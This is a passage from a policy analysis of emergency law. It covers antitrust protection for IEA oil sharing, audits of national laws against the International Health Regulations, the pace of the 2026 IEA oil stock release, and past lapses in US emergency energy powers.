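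The swap itself has no such protection. Under the voluntary agreement, companies may move oil together only after the president determines that an international energy supply emergency exists. A loss of 4 per cent does not require sharing under the treaty and gives the president no basis for the determination. If A and B argued that a private exchange is not "international allocation", which section 252 does not define, they would struggle to show that the agreement contemplated their swap, since its provisions on moving oil are about allocation.

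A also has no contract defense, so if it promised an airline fuel from the Texas refinery and delivers three weeks late, it must rely on the terms of the contract.

Now suppose the loss reaches 9 per cent, the IEA starts its sharing system and the president makes the determination. A and B are covered if they offer the swap to the IEA and the IEA accepts it under the Second Plan. They must report the swap to the Energy and Justice departments within 72 hours after the end of the week, unless the plan sets its own reporting rules. A can also use the contract defense against the airline.

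If companies arrange the same swap by telephone without involving the IEA, it is a Type 1 transaction, which the Second Plan does not protect. In 1981 the voluntary agreement still listed purchases, loans and exchanges of oil between participants among the actions they could take in an emergency. The 1998 text replaces that clause with the Second Plan but still allows participants to share tankers, pipelines and storage.

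In 2022 and 2026, as in the first version of this example, governments released stocks without starting the sharing system. The antitrust defense therefore could not have protected companies that redirected cargoes together. It could have protected companies that advised the IEA at monitored meetings, but a company has to plead the defense only if it is sued or prosecuted.

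## Finding the gaps in national health emergency laws

The gap in US antitrust protection that hampered the IEA's planning for the Gulf War stayed open until 1998. Governments can look for such gaps before an emergency by comparing their own law with every duty they have accepted. This is harder in health than in oil because the IHR cover far more activities than the oil treaty, and the powers to carry them out usually lie with several ministries and often several levels of government.

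### How to audit a country's law

The auditor lists the duties the IHR place on the state, finds the legal power that lets a particular official meet each one, and marks the duties for which no adequate power exists. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005) Toolkit for implementation in national legislation* (2009) contains an assessment tool for this purpose and examples of national laws. The *RTSL Checklist and Template for IHR Legal Analysis* (2025), from the non-profit health organisation Resolve to Save Lives, adds a template for the finished report.

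The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* lists duties to report events, maintain capacities and designate an office to communicate with WHO (the National Focal Point). The IHR also contain many smaller rules that affect national law. A state must reply within 24 hours when WHO asks it to verify a report. It may compel a traveller to undergo quarantine only in accordance with its own law, and it must then provide food, water and medical care. It generally may not charge travellers for the quarantine.

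Gonzalez-Martin, Kandel and Omaar (2019) note in *National legislation in implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* that states and WHO have interpreted the IHR as covering biological, chemical and radiological events, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. An auditor therefore has to read the law on ports, aviation, food, radiation and data protection as well as the public health act.

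When looking for the matching power, the auditor should check what sort of document contains it. WHO's *Strengthening national legislation around the International Health Regulations (IHR)* counts guidelines and other non-binding instruments as national legislation. These are enough for duties that a government can meet by organising itself, such as naming a focal point, which a minister can do by letter. But a guideline cannot authorise an official to detain a passenger against their will.

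It helps to test each power against a hypothetical case. Suppose a passenger with suspected Ebola wants to leave the airport on a Saturday night. The auditor should be able to name the official who may stop her, the section that allows it, how long she can be held, and what happens if she refuses to stay. If nobody in the health ministry can answer, the law may have a gap even if the country has a modern public health act.

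### What scores and surveys show

Every state must send WHO an annual self-assessment, the States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Report (SPAR). Officials rate their country on a five-level scale for each indicator, and WHO converts the levels into percentages.

Vasic, Karadzic and colleagues (2022), in *Strengths and weaknesses in the implementation of the IHR (2005)*, analysed the 2019 reports of 15 European countries with relatively low incomes. The countries rated themselves at 69 per cent on average across all 13 capacities, and highest on legislation and financing, at 78 per cent.

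These scores are useful for following one country over time, and a low score is probably accurate, since governments have little reason to exaggerate their weaknesses. A high score is weaker evidence. The 2019 form combined law and money in one capacity, so a good budget could hide a poor statute.

A high score also does not mean that an order would survive in court. Spain had the highest overall score in the group, 84 per cent, but in July 2021 its Constitutional Court ruled that the government had used the wrong emergency power to confine people to their homes in March 2020. The government had declared a state of alarm, but the court held that so severe a restriction required a state of exception, which parliament must authorise in advance. Spain had an emergency law and used it at once, and a self-assessment would have had trouble detecting that the law did not allow such confinement under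 a state of alarm.

Joint External Evaluations, in which a country's own experts and an outside team assess its capacities together, provide a partial check. These evaluations are voluntary, and the United States completed one in 2016, according to KFF's *The International Health Regulations and the U.S*. The outside team can question a generous rating, but it depends heavily on documents and explanations from the host government and does not have time to read every statute.

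A committee of outside experts reviewed how the IHR had worked during COVID-19 and reported to WHO's member states in May 2021. It concluded that many failures came from poor implementation rather than from the text of the regulations. It urged states to bring their laws into line with the regulations and to give their focal points more authority. The committee relied on documents, interviews and submissions and did not audit statutes one by one, so its report supports the view that gaps are common but gives no count of them.

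Academic work supports the same view, with similar limits. *National public health law* argues that many nations lack the basic laws they need to comply with the IHR, or have laws that are outdated or badly designed. It adds that national health laws are often hard to find, which makes the claim difficult to test. *Pandemic influenza control in Europe* reports on a three-year study of public health laws in the EU and five other countries, and its full title includes the phrase "constraints resulting from incoherent public health laws". That research predates COVID-19, after which many of these countries rewrote their laws.

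*Lessons learnt from implementation of the International Health Regulations*, a systematic review, found 33 articles from 60 countries on legislation, policy and financing. In Brazil, new laws and guidelines were not enough without training and a way to enforce them, a problem that an audit of the written laws alone would miss.

### Five national laws

The table shows who holds the emergency powers in five countries.

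| Country | Main laws | Who can give orders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | National Health Security Act 2007, Biosecurity Act 2015 | Federal health minister, and the states under their own laws | Federal emergency powers cover only communicable diseases |
| Germany | IHR implementing act of 2013, Infection Protection Act | Mostly the states | Measures can differ between states |
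| United Kingdom (England and Wales) | Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, as amended in 2008 | Ministers by regulation, magistrates for individuals | Ministers must write many of the rules during the emergency |
| United States | Public Health Service Act | Federal government at the border and between states, the states elsewhere | Federal government cannot generally make states report cases |
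| Nigeria (in 2020) | Quarantine Act of 1926 | President, or state governors if he has not acted | Old list of diseases and very small fines |

These laws have four kinds of weakness. A government may have no power at all, or the power may belong to the wrong level of government. Officials may lack authority to share data, or they may have ample power and use it in ways that conflict with the International Health Regulations (IHR).

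One kind of gap is a missing power. In early February 2020, Britain quarantined people returning from Wuhan, but officials had no quick way to detain anyone who decided to leave. Under the 1984 act, they could apply to a magistrate for an order against an individual. On 10 February the health secretary used another part of the act to make regulations that allowed detention, and they came into force the same morning.

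In 2008 Parliament gave ministers broad powers to make rules against infection and contamination, including rules to give effect to an "international agreement or arrangement" on the spread of disease. In an urgent case ministers can make rules that take effect immediately, but these normally lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approves them. This kind of law leaves gaps in the detail but lets a government fill them quickly. Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate laws, which an audit of the United Kingdom would also have to cover.

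When COVID-19 arrived, Nigeria had a colonial-era law, the Quarantine Act of 1926, which named cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox and typhus as dangerous infectious diseases and let the president add others. President Muhammadu Buhari used it on 30 March 2020 to lock down Lagos, Ogun and the federal capital. The Act gave him enough power, but the penalty for disobeying was up to six months in prison or a fine of 200 naira, about half a US dollar at the time. With no penalty between a trivial fine and prison, the government had no proportionate way to enforce a lockdown on a large company.

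Federal countries accept the International Health Regulations (IHR) as a single state, but their constitutions often leave public health to regional governments, so the national government may lack the power to carry out its commitments. The United States accepted the IHR in 2006 with a reservation about federalism. For capacities that fall under state jurisdiction, the federal government promised only to bring the obligations to the states' attention with a favourable recommendation. The EU declared its understanding that this did not call the obligations themselves into question.

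Federal quarantine power in the United States comes mainly from section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which allows measures against diseases arriving from abroad or spreading between states. Officials may detain people only for diseases that the president has listed by executive order. In August 2021 the Supreme Court refused to read section 361 as authorising a nationwide eviction ban, because the section's examples, such as inspection and fumigation, are more direct ways of stopping disease. A president who wanted to apply a WHO recommendation inside every state would therefore need the states' help or a new act of Congress.

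Germany had a similar problem and changed its law during the pandemic. Its 2013 act implements the IHR by assigning tasks such as communication with WHO and by naming the airports and ports that must maintain special capacities. But the states carry out the Infection Protection Act. In March 2020 parliament gave the federal health ministry additional powers that apply when the Bundestag, the lower house, declares an "epidemic situation of national significance".

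The Bundestag later defined that situation by law. The definition can be met if WHO has declared a PHEIC and a dangerous disease threatens to enter Germany, or if a dangerous disease is spreading dynamically across several German states. A WHO declaration is thus only part of one alternative, and elected members still decide. By contrast, the US definitions that Texas and Oklahoma challenged let a WHO declaration count as an emergency without a domestic decision.

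An audit of a federal country's health emergency laws is incomplete if it covers only national statutes. In Nigeria, for example, governors can make rules under the 1926 act if the president has not, and Lagos did so in March 2020. Health Ethics and Law Consulting's *The International Health Regulation (2005) Implementation in Nigeria* (2025) therefore discusses a legal assessment below the national level.

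**No authority to share data.** A country with strong quarantine powers can still fail to notify WHO in time if the responsible office does not know about the outbreak. In the United States, state laws require doctors and laboratories to report cases to state authorities. The states then send data to the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in most cases voluntarily. In 2020 Congress required laboratories to report COVID-19 test results to the federal government, but only for the duration of the declared emergency, which ended in May 2023.

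This arrangement usually works because state health officials want federal help. It is most likely to fail when a state government has a political or economic reason to play down an outbreak. The IHR have the same weakness internationally, since WHO also depends on governments to report information that may harm them.

**Powers used against the commitment.** On 30 January 2020, WHO declared the COVID-19 outbreak a public health emergency of international concern and advised against travel and trade restrictions. The next day President Trump suspended the entry of most foreigners who had recently been in China, and Australia announced a similar ban on 1 February. Both governments used immigration law, so an auditor who read only their health statutes would have missed these powers.

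Critics sometimes understate how hard it is to judge whether such bans broke the IHR. Article 43 lets states take stricter measures than WHO recommends, but a measure may not restrict travel more than reasonably available alternatives that give the appropriate level of protection. States must rely on scientific evidence or, if there is too little, on the available information. If a measure keeps travellers out or delays them for more than 24 hours, the state must normally tell WHO within 48 hours and explain why. It must also review the measure within three months.

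Defenders of the early bans can point out that governments had to act when little was known about the virus. But the bans mostly exempted citizens, who could carry the virus just as easily. A government with a constitutional duty to admit its citizens can partly justify that exemption, but it then has to explain why testing or quarantine would not have worked for foreigners too.

Travel bans also make other governments less willing to report outbreaks. South Africa reported the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had barred travellers from southern Africa. The next government to find a new variant may well hesitate to report it. A national law can reduce this problem by applying the Article 43 test to every travel restriction, including those under immigration law, and by ending a restriction automatically if the government has not sent WHO its reasons in time.

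### The 2024 amendments

The 2024 amendments give states several things to check but require few new emergency powers. The new National IHR Authority can be the same body as the focal point. Article 4 now expressly requires states to adjust their laws or administrative arrangements if necessary. A letter from a minister may be enough to designate the authority, unless the authority needs information or cooperation that other agencies can lawfully refuse.

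The amended text adds prevention to the capacities that every state must develop. *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)* (Berman and Sharma, 2024) puts the absence of "deep prevention" first among the main shortcomings of the 2005 text. The term usually means stopping diseases from passing from animals to humans. A state must also take all practicable measures to ensure that airlines and shipping companies apply on board the health measures it has adopted, which requires power over private firms.

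The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a PHEIC that involves a communicable disease and meets further conditions on the disease's spread, its effects on health systems and society, and the need for coordinated action. Such a declaration does not make WHO's recommendations binding, as the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* stresses.

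The new term "pandemic emergency" matters for the triggers in national laws. *A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states' inclusion of public health* (2024) examined whether national emergency laws use the terms "PHEIC", "pandemic" or "health emergency". A law that refers to a PHEIC needs no change, because every pandemic emergency is also a PHEIC. A law that refers to a "pandemic" declared by WHO is less reliable. When WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic in March 2020, the IHR had no such category, so it was unclear what counted as a declaration.

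The eleven states that rejected the amendments were Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they first needed parliamentary approval and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. The other four appear to have objected on political grounds.

The timetable caused many of these rejections. In 2022 WHO's members shortened the period for rejecting future amendments from 18 months to 10, so the deadline fell on 19 July 2025. The German cabinet approved its bill only three days earlier. The Bundestag has since passed it, and the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations* notes that it also needs the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states. In May the Council of the European Union (2025) invited member states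 to accept the amendments without reservations, but five rejected them. Governments that want to change an emergency agreement quickly have to allow time for parliaments that must vote on it.

Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected the shorter period, so the 2024 amendments were due to bind them only from 19 September 2026, unless they rejected those too.

The amendments also created a committee of states to support implementation. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) reported in *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight* that the committee's first meeting would run from 31 August to 2 September 2026. Its draft terms of reference covered the legal instruments that empower national authorities. The committee could give governments a regular occasion to compare their audits, although it cannot penalise a state whose law falls short.

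### Where the United States stands

The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025 (Aboulenein, 2025, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*). WHO's Director-General replied that the decision rested on "inaccuracies" (Health Policy Watch, *US rejection of international rules on health threats is based on inaccuracies*). He added that the United States had played an active role in negotiating the text.

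The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice. It is unclear whether the earlier version of the IHR still binds it. The IHR let countries outside WHO join them, and let those countries withdraw with six months' notice, but they do not cover a member that leaves WHO. On one reading, the United States accepted the IHR in its own right and remains bound until it withdraws from them. On another, its obligation depended on WHO membership and ended when it left. The US government is unlikely to act on the first reading.

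The change has much less effect on domestic powers. Section 361 dates from 1944 and does not depend on WHO membership, so federal officials can still quarantine travellers and choose to send information to WHO. Under the second reading, the United States has the opposite of the usual gap, because it keeps the power to act but has no international duty to do so.

### An audit of Australia

Australia has two laws that Parliament wrote with the IHR in mind, and the country did not reject the amendments. The table shows the audit applied to Australia's main duties.

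| Duty under the IHR | Matching power or rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name a focal point and a National IHR Authority | The 2007 act provides for a focal point but, as passed, predates the second office | Partly met, and a written designation could complete it |
| Detect and assess events quickly | State laws require reports from doctors and laboratories, and an intergovernmental agreement governs reports to the federal government | Met, but reporting by the states rests mainly on the agreement |
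| Notify WHO within 24 hours of assessment | The 2007 act lets officials share health information, including personal data, with WHO | Met |
| Examine and isolate travellers | The Biosecurity Act allows control orders for people who may have a listed disease | Met for listed diseases |
| Respond to chemical and radiological events | A listed disease must be communicable | Not met by this act |
| Inspect and treat ships and aircraft | Biosecurity Act | Met |
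| Be able to carry out WHO recommendations | Section 477 of the Biosecurity Act | Met |
| Keep travel measures within Article 43 | Section 477 limits what the minister may require | Mostly met |
| Do not charge travellers for quarantine | State governments set their own fees | Conflict |

The powers work quickly for an infectious disease. The Commonwealth chief medical officer added the new coronavirus to the list of human diseases on 21 January 2020, nine days before WHO declared a PHEIC. On 18 March the governor-general declared a human biosecurity emergency, which can last up to three months at a time. The health minister could then impose any requirement he was satisfied was necessary to control the disease.

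Section 477 also lets the minister impose a requirement to give effect to a WHO recommendation. The power therefore does not depend on a binding international obligation, and the minister still decides whether to use it.

A radiation leak that made travellers ill would fall outside these emergency powers, because radiation sickness is not communicable. Australia would have to rely on federal radiation law and the states' emergency laws, so a complete audit would have to cover each of them. The simplest fix would be a separate emergency declaration for contamination, like the wider power Britain created in 2008.

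The limits on the minister's power closely resemble those in Article 43. A requirement must be likely to work, must be no more restrictive or intrusive than the circumstances require, and may last only as long as necessary. But the Biosecurity Act does not expressly require the minister to tell WHO about a serious travel restriction within 48 hours.

The minister tested these limits in 2021. From 3 to 15 May, it was a crime for anyone, including Australian citizens, to enter Australia within 14 days of being in India. The maximum penalty was five years in prison, a fine of A$66,600 or both. The Federal Court rejected a challenge on 10 May, but it considered only Australian law and did not decide whether Australia had complied with the IHR. The government argued that infected arrivals were overloading quarantine facilities. A critic could reply that it should have expanded those facilities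 before making it a crime for citizens to come home.

Quarantine fees are a clearer problem. From March 2020 the states ran compulsory hotel quarantine for arrivals, largely under their own laws. New South Wales began charging returning travellers A$3,000 per adult in July 2020. Article 40 of the IHR forbids charges for "appropriate isolation or quarantine requirements of travellers", except for people seeking temporary or permanent residence. The IHR allow charges for measures that benefit the traveller, and a state could argue that a hotel room and meals do so, but that argument is weak when the traveller may not leave the room. The federal parliament has constitutional power over quarantine, so it could forbid these fees with a short amendment to the Biosecurity Act.

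## Timing the law from an IEA decision to oil on the market

An audit can show that an official has the power to act, but not how long the official will take to use it. The March 2026 oil release allows a rough measurement of that delay, because the decision has an exact date and the IEA has published running totals of the barrels released.

After a government takes the legal step that frees its oil, someone still has to find buyers, sign contracts and move the oil from a tank or cavern to a refinery or filling station. A better statute would do little about a slow pipeline or a refiner whose tanks are already full. Only the time before the legal step is complete counts as legal delay, and even some of that may be due to a government choosing to wait when it already has all the powers it needs.

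### From the outbreak of war to the first barrels

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 and blocked most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day in 2025. By 11 March, exports through the strait had fallen below 10 per cent of their pre-war level, according to the IEA (2026). Its executive director, Fatih Birol, had called member governments to an extraordinary meeting on 10 March. The next day, 11 days after the war began, all 32 members agreed to make 400 million barrels available. They set no common deadline, so each country could release its share over a period that suited its circumstances.

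Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said Japan would act before the IEA's formal approval and start releasing oil as early as 16 March, according to MarineLink's *IEA Unleashes Record 400M Barrel Oil Stockpile Release Amid Iran War Disruptions* (2026).

By 15 March members had submitted plans for about 412 million barrels. The IEA (2026) reported that countries in Asia and Oceania would make their stocks available immediately, and those in the Americas and Europe from the end of March. On 19 March the IEA published contributions from 30 countries totalling 426 million barrels and announced that the first oil was already available. Seven of the 30 could not yet say how much would come from public stocks and how much from industry.

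The first releases were therefore due five to about 20 days after the decision. The treaty's formal emergency procedure allows up to 23 days from the Secretariat's finding, so the flexible procedure was no slower at the start. But these are the dates on which governments planned to make oil available. The IEA's announcements do not give the day the first barrel left storage in each country.

### How fast the oil came out

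By 7 October, members had released about 325 million barrels and had about 100 million still to release, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels* (2026). That is an average of 1.55 million barrels a day over the 210 days since the decision. The total reached 349 million by 6 November, according to Boursorama's *Les libérations de pétrole provenant des stocks d'urgence de l'AIE devraient s'accélérer*, which lowers the average to 1.45 million a day.

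World oil output between March and September averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier (Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026)). The release therefore replaced about 19 per cent of the lost supply. The share may be a little lower, because output would probably have grown without the war.

MarineLink calculated in March that 400 million barrels would cover about 20 days of lost supply. That assumes all the oil that used to pass through the strait was lost, but some Gulf oil still got out and producers elsewhere pumped more. At a net loss of 8 million barrels a day, 400 million barrels would last 50 days. Either way, the reserves could only soften the shortage. Consumers made more of the adjustment by using less oil, partly because prices were so high. World demand was 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier in the second quarter and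 3.8 million lower in the third.

A release helps little if the oil only moves from a government's tank to a company's, but this does not seem to have happened on a large scale. Trend's *IEA forecasts global oil demand rise by 2 million barrels in 2027* (2026) reports the IEA's estimate that observed stocks worldwide, public and private, had fallen by 462 million barrels since the war began. That is more than members had released, which suggests that people used most of the emergency oil.

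The IEA expects members to release another 71 million barrels by the end of February 2027, about 0.6 million a day. That would bring the total to about 420 million, almost a year after the decision. The IEA described this pace as roughly double that of September and October. This seems inconsistent with its own totals, which rose by about 24 million barrels between 7 October and 6 November, or 0.8 million a day. Some countries may have reported their releases late, making the early October total too low.

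The shortage of crude oil may be over by the time these last barrels arrive. In October, world supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began. The IEA expected a surplus of 1.7 million barrels a day for the fourth quarter (Lawler 2026, *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover*).

Diesel prices were still close to record levels in many countries in mid-November, and more crude oil does not help if refineries cannot process it. On 2 October the G7 countries agreed to release 100 million barrels over four months, with much of the diesel to come in the first 20 days (UA.News, *IEA accelerated oil reserve release due to tight diesel market*, 2026). JPMorgan's analysts saw this mainly as faster delivery of what members had promised in March (Geo News, 2026). On 15 October the Governing Board agreed to release more than 20 million barrels of diesel as soon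 as possible (Xinhua, *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels*, 2026). A month later, 15 million barrels of diesel were still due by the end of February, almost all from French and German public stocks.

### What held up four countries

The table shows where four countries stood in October. The American figure is an estimate based on the fall in the reserve's level.

| Country | Pledge (million barrels) | Legal step | Released by October (million barrels) | Main source of delay |
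|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 | President authorised the release on 11 March | About 131 (76 per cent) | Too few companies wanted to borrow oil |
| Japan | 79.8 | Government announced a start on 16 March | No total available | None evident |
| Germany | 19.5 | First release in March, second ordinance in force on 22 October | 3.5 or 6.0 (18 or 31 per cent) | Government waited, and companies left some crude |
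| Spain | 11.6 | Dates not available | 3.7 (32 per cent) | Unclear |

In the United States, the law caused almost no delay. The Department of Energy signed its first contracts within nine days of the president's authorisation. It apparently proceeded without a presidential finding because it lent the oil. The president could in any case have signed a finding the same day.

The delay came afterwards, during delivery. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the release would begin the following week and take about 120 days at the planned discharge rates, or about 1.4 million barrels a day (Fuel Oil News' *IEA Countries to Release Oil Amid Middle East Conflict* (2026)). But the reserve fell from 415.4 million barrels on 20 March to 325.7 million at the end of June, according to Libnanews' *Petróleo* (2026), which is about 0.9 million a day. At that pace the government would have delivered about 60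 per cent of its pledge by its mid-July deadline. From July to October the reserve fell by only 0.35 million barrels a day.

Weak demand explains much of the gap, since companies took little more than half of the oil on offer in May. Tendering also took longer in the autumn. The Department of Energy opened its last tender on 29 September and closed it a week later, but did not announce awards until 29 October, for delivery in November and December. In March, the department had needed about a week from invitation to first contracts.

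The reserve's physical limits will matter more from now on. It held 270.5 million barrels on 27 November, the lowest level since 1982, and analysts expected about 240 million once companies had collected the rest of their oil. Scripps News' *US emergency oil stockpile plunges to lows not seen since 1982* quotes oil consultant Andy Lipow, who expected withdrawals to become much slower as the caverns emptied. Analysts disagree about how low the level can go without damaging the caverns.

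Japan started releasing oil five days after the IEA's decision and 16 days after the war began. The government planned to supply 54 million barrels of crude from public stocks and 25.8 million barrels of products from industry. Japan depends heavily on Middle Eastern oil, so it had an unusually strong reason to hurry. In September Wright said that Japan and the United States were delivering on their commitments, but neither his statement nor the IEA's totals show how much Japan had released by any given date.

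Germany used its release law quickly once, then did not use it again for months. In March the government offered 600,000 tonnes of crude and products from the EBV, its public stockholding body, and companies took about 470,000. Hansen (2026) reports in *Bundesrat macht Weg für Freigabe weiterer Ölreserven frei* that they bought all the diesel and jet fuel but only about 270,000 of the 400,000 tonnes of crude, because their tanks were still well filled.

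Germany released little or nothing more until October. On 2 October a government spokesman expressed reluctance to release diesel, saying that the markets should not be unsettled further and that he knew of no new request from the IEA (Reuters' *Bundesregierung zeigt sich zurückhaltend zu Freigabe von Dieselreserven* (2026)). The G7 reached its agreement that day, after President Trump warned that he might ban diesel exports if other countries did not release more. The Bundesrat approved a new ordinance on 16 October, and the government published it on 21 October. It took effect the next day.

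The legal process, counted from the G7 agreement, therefore took at most 20 of the 225 days between the IEA's decision and the second ordinance. The government spent most of the rest deciding whether to act. It is unclear why this ordinance went to the Bundesrat, since the economy ministry can release emergency stocks without the Bundesrat's consent, but the reason may be that this was a second and larger release.

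Sources also disagree about how much oil Germany still owed. Hansen counts the 3.5 million barrels that companies took in March, which leaves about 16 million. The economy ministry, cited in dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung gibt weiteren Teil der Ölreserve frei*, counts 6 million released and 13.5 million remaining. The new ordinance lowers the EBV's stockholding duty from 90 to 82 days, a cut of 1.73 million tonnes according to Berliner Zeitung's *Ölreserve*. That is roughly 13 million barrels, which is closer to the ministry's remaining amount than to Hansen's.

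By 15 October Spain had released 3.7 million of the 11.5 million barrels it had promised, and it planned to release another 4.4 million that month, according to Dnews' *The IEA Speeds Up the Release of Oil Stocks* (2026), which cites Reuters. Since all of this was industry oil, the government in principle only had to lower the companies' stockholding duty. The release may have been slow because the government lowered the duty in stages or because companies were slow to sell. Telling which would require the dates and sizes of the reductions.

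On 29 September Wright complained that several European countries "have released only a fraction" of what they had pledged. The German and Spanish figures support him. But by early October, well after its own deadline, the United States had delivered only about 76 per cent of its pledge. That is about the same share as all the other members together, which had delivered about 194 million of 254 million barrels.

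### Comparison with earlier releases

The IEA had organised five collective actions before 2026. The table compares how quickly members decided and what happened to the American oil, which is the best documented.

| Collective action | Time from event to decision | Volume agreed (million barrels) | American oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, Gulf War | Plan agreed on 11 January and activated on 17 January, as the air war began | 2.5 a day | About half of the 34 million offered found buyers |
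| 2005, Hurricane Katrina | 4 days | 60 | 11 million of the 30 million offered found buyers |
| 2011, Libyan civil war | About 4 months | 60 | Buyers took all of the roughly 30 million offered |
| March 2022, Ukraine | 5 days | 62.7 | 30 million pledged, share delivered on time unclear |
| April 2022, Ukraine | 36 days | 120 | Part of a 180-million-barrel sale planned over six months, with the last deliveries in December |
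| 2026, Iran war | 11 days | 400 | About 60 per cent delivered by the deadline, at best |

The time to reach a decision varied from a few days to several months, and legal procedure explains little of the difference. The Governing Board could have met as quickly over Libya in 2011 as it did after Katrina, but governments took longer to agree that the loss of Libyan oil justified a release. In 1991 they had agreed on the plan in advance and only needed to activate it. This was the fastest method of the six, but it was possible only because governments expected the war.

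In these releases, the US government could order a sale within days, but it could not make companies buy the oil. Much of the oil offered in 1991 and 2005 went unsold, and deliveries in 2022 and 2026 took longer than planned. Buyers took all the oil offered only in 2011, in one of the smaller sales.

A proper comparison needs the date of first physical delivery for every country, but nobody appears to have published a complete set of these dates for any of the six actions. The closest substitute is the 13 days that US sales procedures allow, which may differ from the actual delivery time.

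Data on the share of oil delivered on schedule is also missing for almost every country except the United States. MarineLink reports that members "released 182.7 million barrels" in 2022, but this is exactly the sum of the two volumes they had agreed to release, so it probably repeats the pledge and cannot show whether members kept it. In 2026 most countries could not formally be late, because the IEA had let each choose its own timetable.

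### Were public stocks faster?

The 2026 figures do not support the idea that governments with their own oil move faster, although this seems plausible since they do not depend on private companies to sell. Germany and Spain had both released less than a third of their pledges by October, even though Germany used public stocks and Spain used industry stocks.

If anything, the totals suggest the opposite. In March, members pledged 280 million barrels from public stocks and 147 million from industry stocks and extra production. In November, 71 million barrels were still to come, at least 85 per cent of them from public stocks. At least 60 million barrels, or more than a fifth, of the public pledges were therefore outstanding, compared with at most about 11 million, or about 7 per cent, of the rest. These figures are approximate because members could change the split and some released more than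 they had promised.

This result is plausible because a government that lowers a company's stockholding duty does not have to hold a tender, sign a contract or arrange delivery. The oil is often already in the tanks of a company that sells fuel every day. A public agency has to find someone who will take its oil, and in the United States and Germany companies declined some of it.

But part of the difference may come from how governments count. Hansen's figure for Germany includes only the oil that companies actually took. A country that relies on industry stocks may instead count its oil as released on the day it lowers the obligation, whether or not companies sell it. The IEA does not explain in its announcements which method each country uses. The figures are therefore some evidence that lowering the obligation is the quicker legal step, but they do not show that the oil reached consumers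 any sooner.

Countries also needed oil at different times, which makes the comparison harder. Japan needed it at once, but Europe's worst shortage, of diesel, came months later, so a European government that kept its diesel until October may have used it better than one that sold it in March. Politics also affected the timing. According to Al Bayan's *Who Will Refill the Oil Reserves?* (2026), the analytics firm Kpler had expected the pressure for releases to fade after the US midterm elections on 3 November, and doubted that all the announced barrels would reach the market. But ten days after the vote, the IEA's new schedule pointed to faster releases.

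To compare the two systems properly, researchers would need four dates for each country: when it adopted the legal act, when the first buyer signed a contract, and when the first and last oil left storage. They would also need the volume that left storage each month. A stockholding law could require the holder to publish this information. The United States already publishes the level of its reserve every week, so its missed deadline is easier to measure than other countries'.

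## Keeping the power in force

A government can release oil within days of an IEA decision only if its emergency law is already in force. In the United States, this was uncertain for much of the 1980s and 1990s. Congress had put expiry dates on several of EPCA's emergency powers, and it let one or more of them lapse at least seven times between 1982 and 2000.

### Nine renewals in three years

Section 252, which protects oil companies that cooperate with the IEA from antitrust suits, was originally due to end on 30 June 1979. The notes on the section in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* list nine acts that moved this date between June 1979 and August 1982. Six became law on the day the protection was due to end, one became law two days before, and two became law after the date had passed.

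Some of the extensions were very short. The second, of 31 October 1979, lasted 30 days. The eighth, of 19 July 1982, revived a protection that had ended on 1 July, but only until 1 August. Seven of the nine acts changed nothing in section 252 except the date.

The short extensions of 1982 coincided with a larger dispute over the president's power to allocate oil within the United States and control its price. That power had expired in September 1981, and many members of Congress wanted a standby replacement. Congress passed the Standby Petroleum Allocation Act, but President Reagan vetoed it on 20 March 1982, arguing that the market would handle a shortage better than government controls. The Senate failed to override the veto. Congress then extended section 252 for two months, then for one month, and then for the rest of July.

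The Energy Emergency Preparedness Act of 3 August ended the series. It extended the antitrust protection to the end of 1983 and added the conditions that now restrict section 251, the power to order companies to send oil abroad. It did not revive the general allocation power.

### The gaps from 1982 to 2000

The table gives the date on which each power expired and the date on which its renewal became law.

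| Expired | Renewed | Days between | Powers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1982 | 19 July 1982 | 18 | Antitrust protection |
| 1 August 1982 | 3 August 1982 | 2 | Antitrust protection |
| 31 December 1983 | 20 March 1984 | 80 | Antitrust protection |
| 30 June 1985 | 2 July 1985 | 2 | Antitrust protection |
| 30 September 1994 (probable) | 22 October 1994 | 22 | Reserve and IEA powers |
| 30 September 1996 (probable) | 14 October 1996 | 14 | Reserve and IEA powers |
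| 30 September 1997 | 1 June 1998 | 244 | Reserve and IEA powers |
| 30 September 1999 | 5 October 1999 | 5 | Reserve and IEA powers |
| 31 March 2000 | 9 November 2000 | 223 | Reserve and IEA powers |

The gaps add up to 610 days, or about 20 months. The later ones were more serious because by then one expiration date applied to all of EPCA's Title I, which covers the oil reserve, and another to all of Title II, which covers cooperation with the IEA. The two dates normally moved together.

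The probable dates are inferences. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Energy Policy and Conservation Act Amendments of 1994* (1994), a bill that would have renewed both titles until 1999, shows that both were due to expire in 1994. The bill changed only the year, as later renewals often did, so the day was probably 30 September, as in 1997.

Congress does not seem to have passed interim extensions during the two long gaps. The U.S. Code lists the acts that changed the reserve's expiry date, and none falls between October 1996 and June 1998 or between October 1999 and November 2000. A separate act could have extended the powers without amending that date, but the June 1998 renewal replaced "1997" with "1999" and did not mention such an act.

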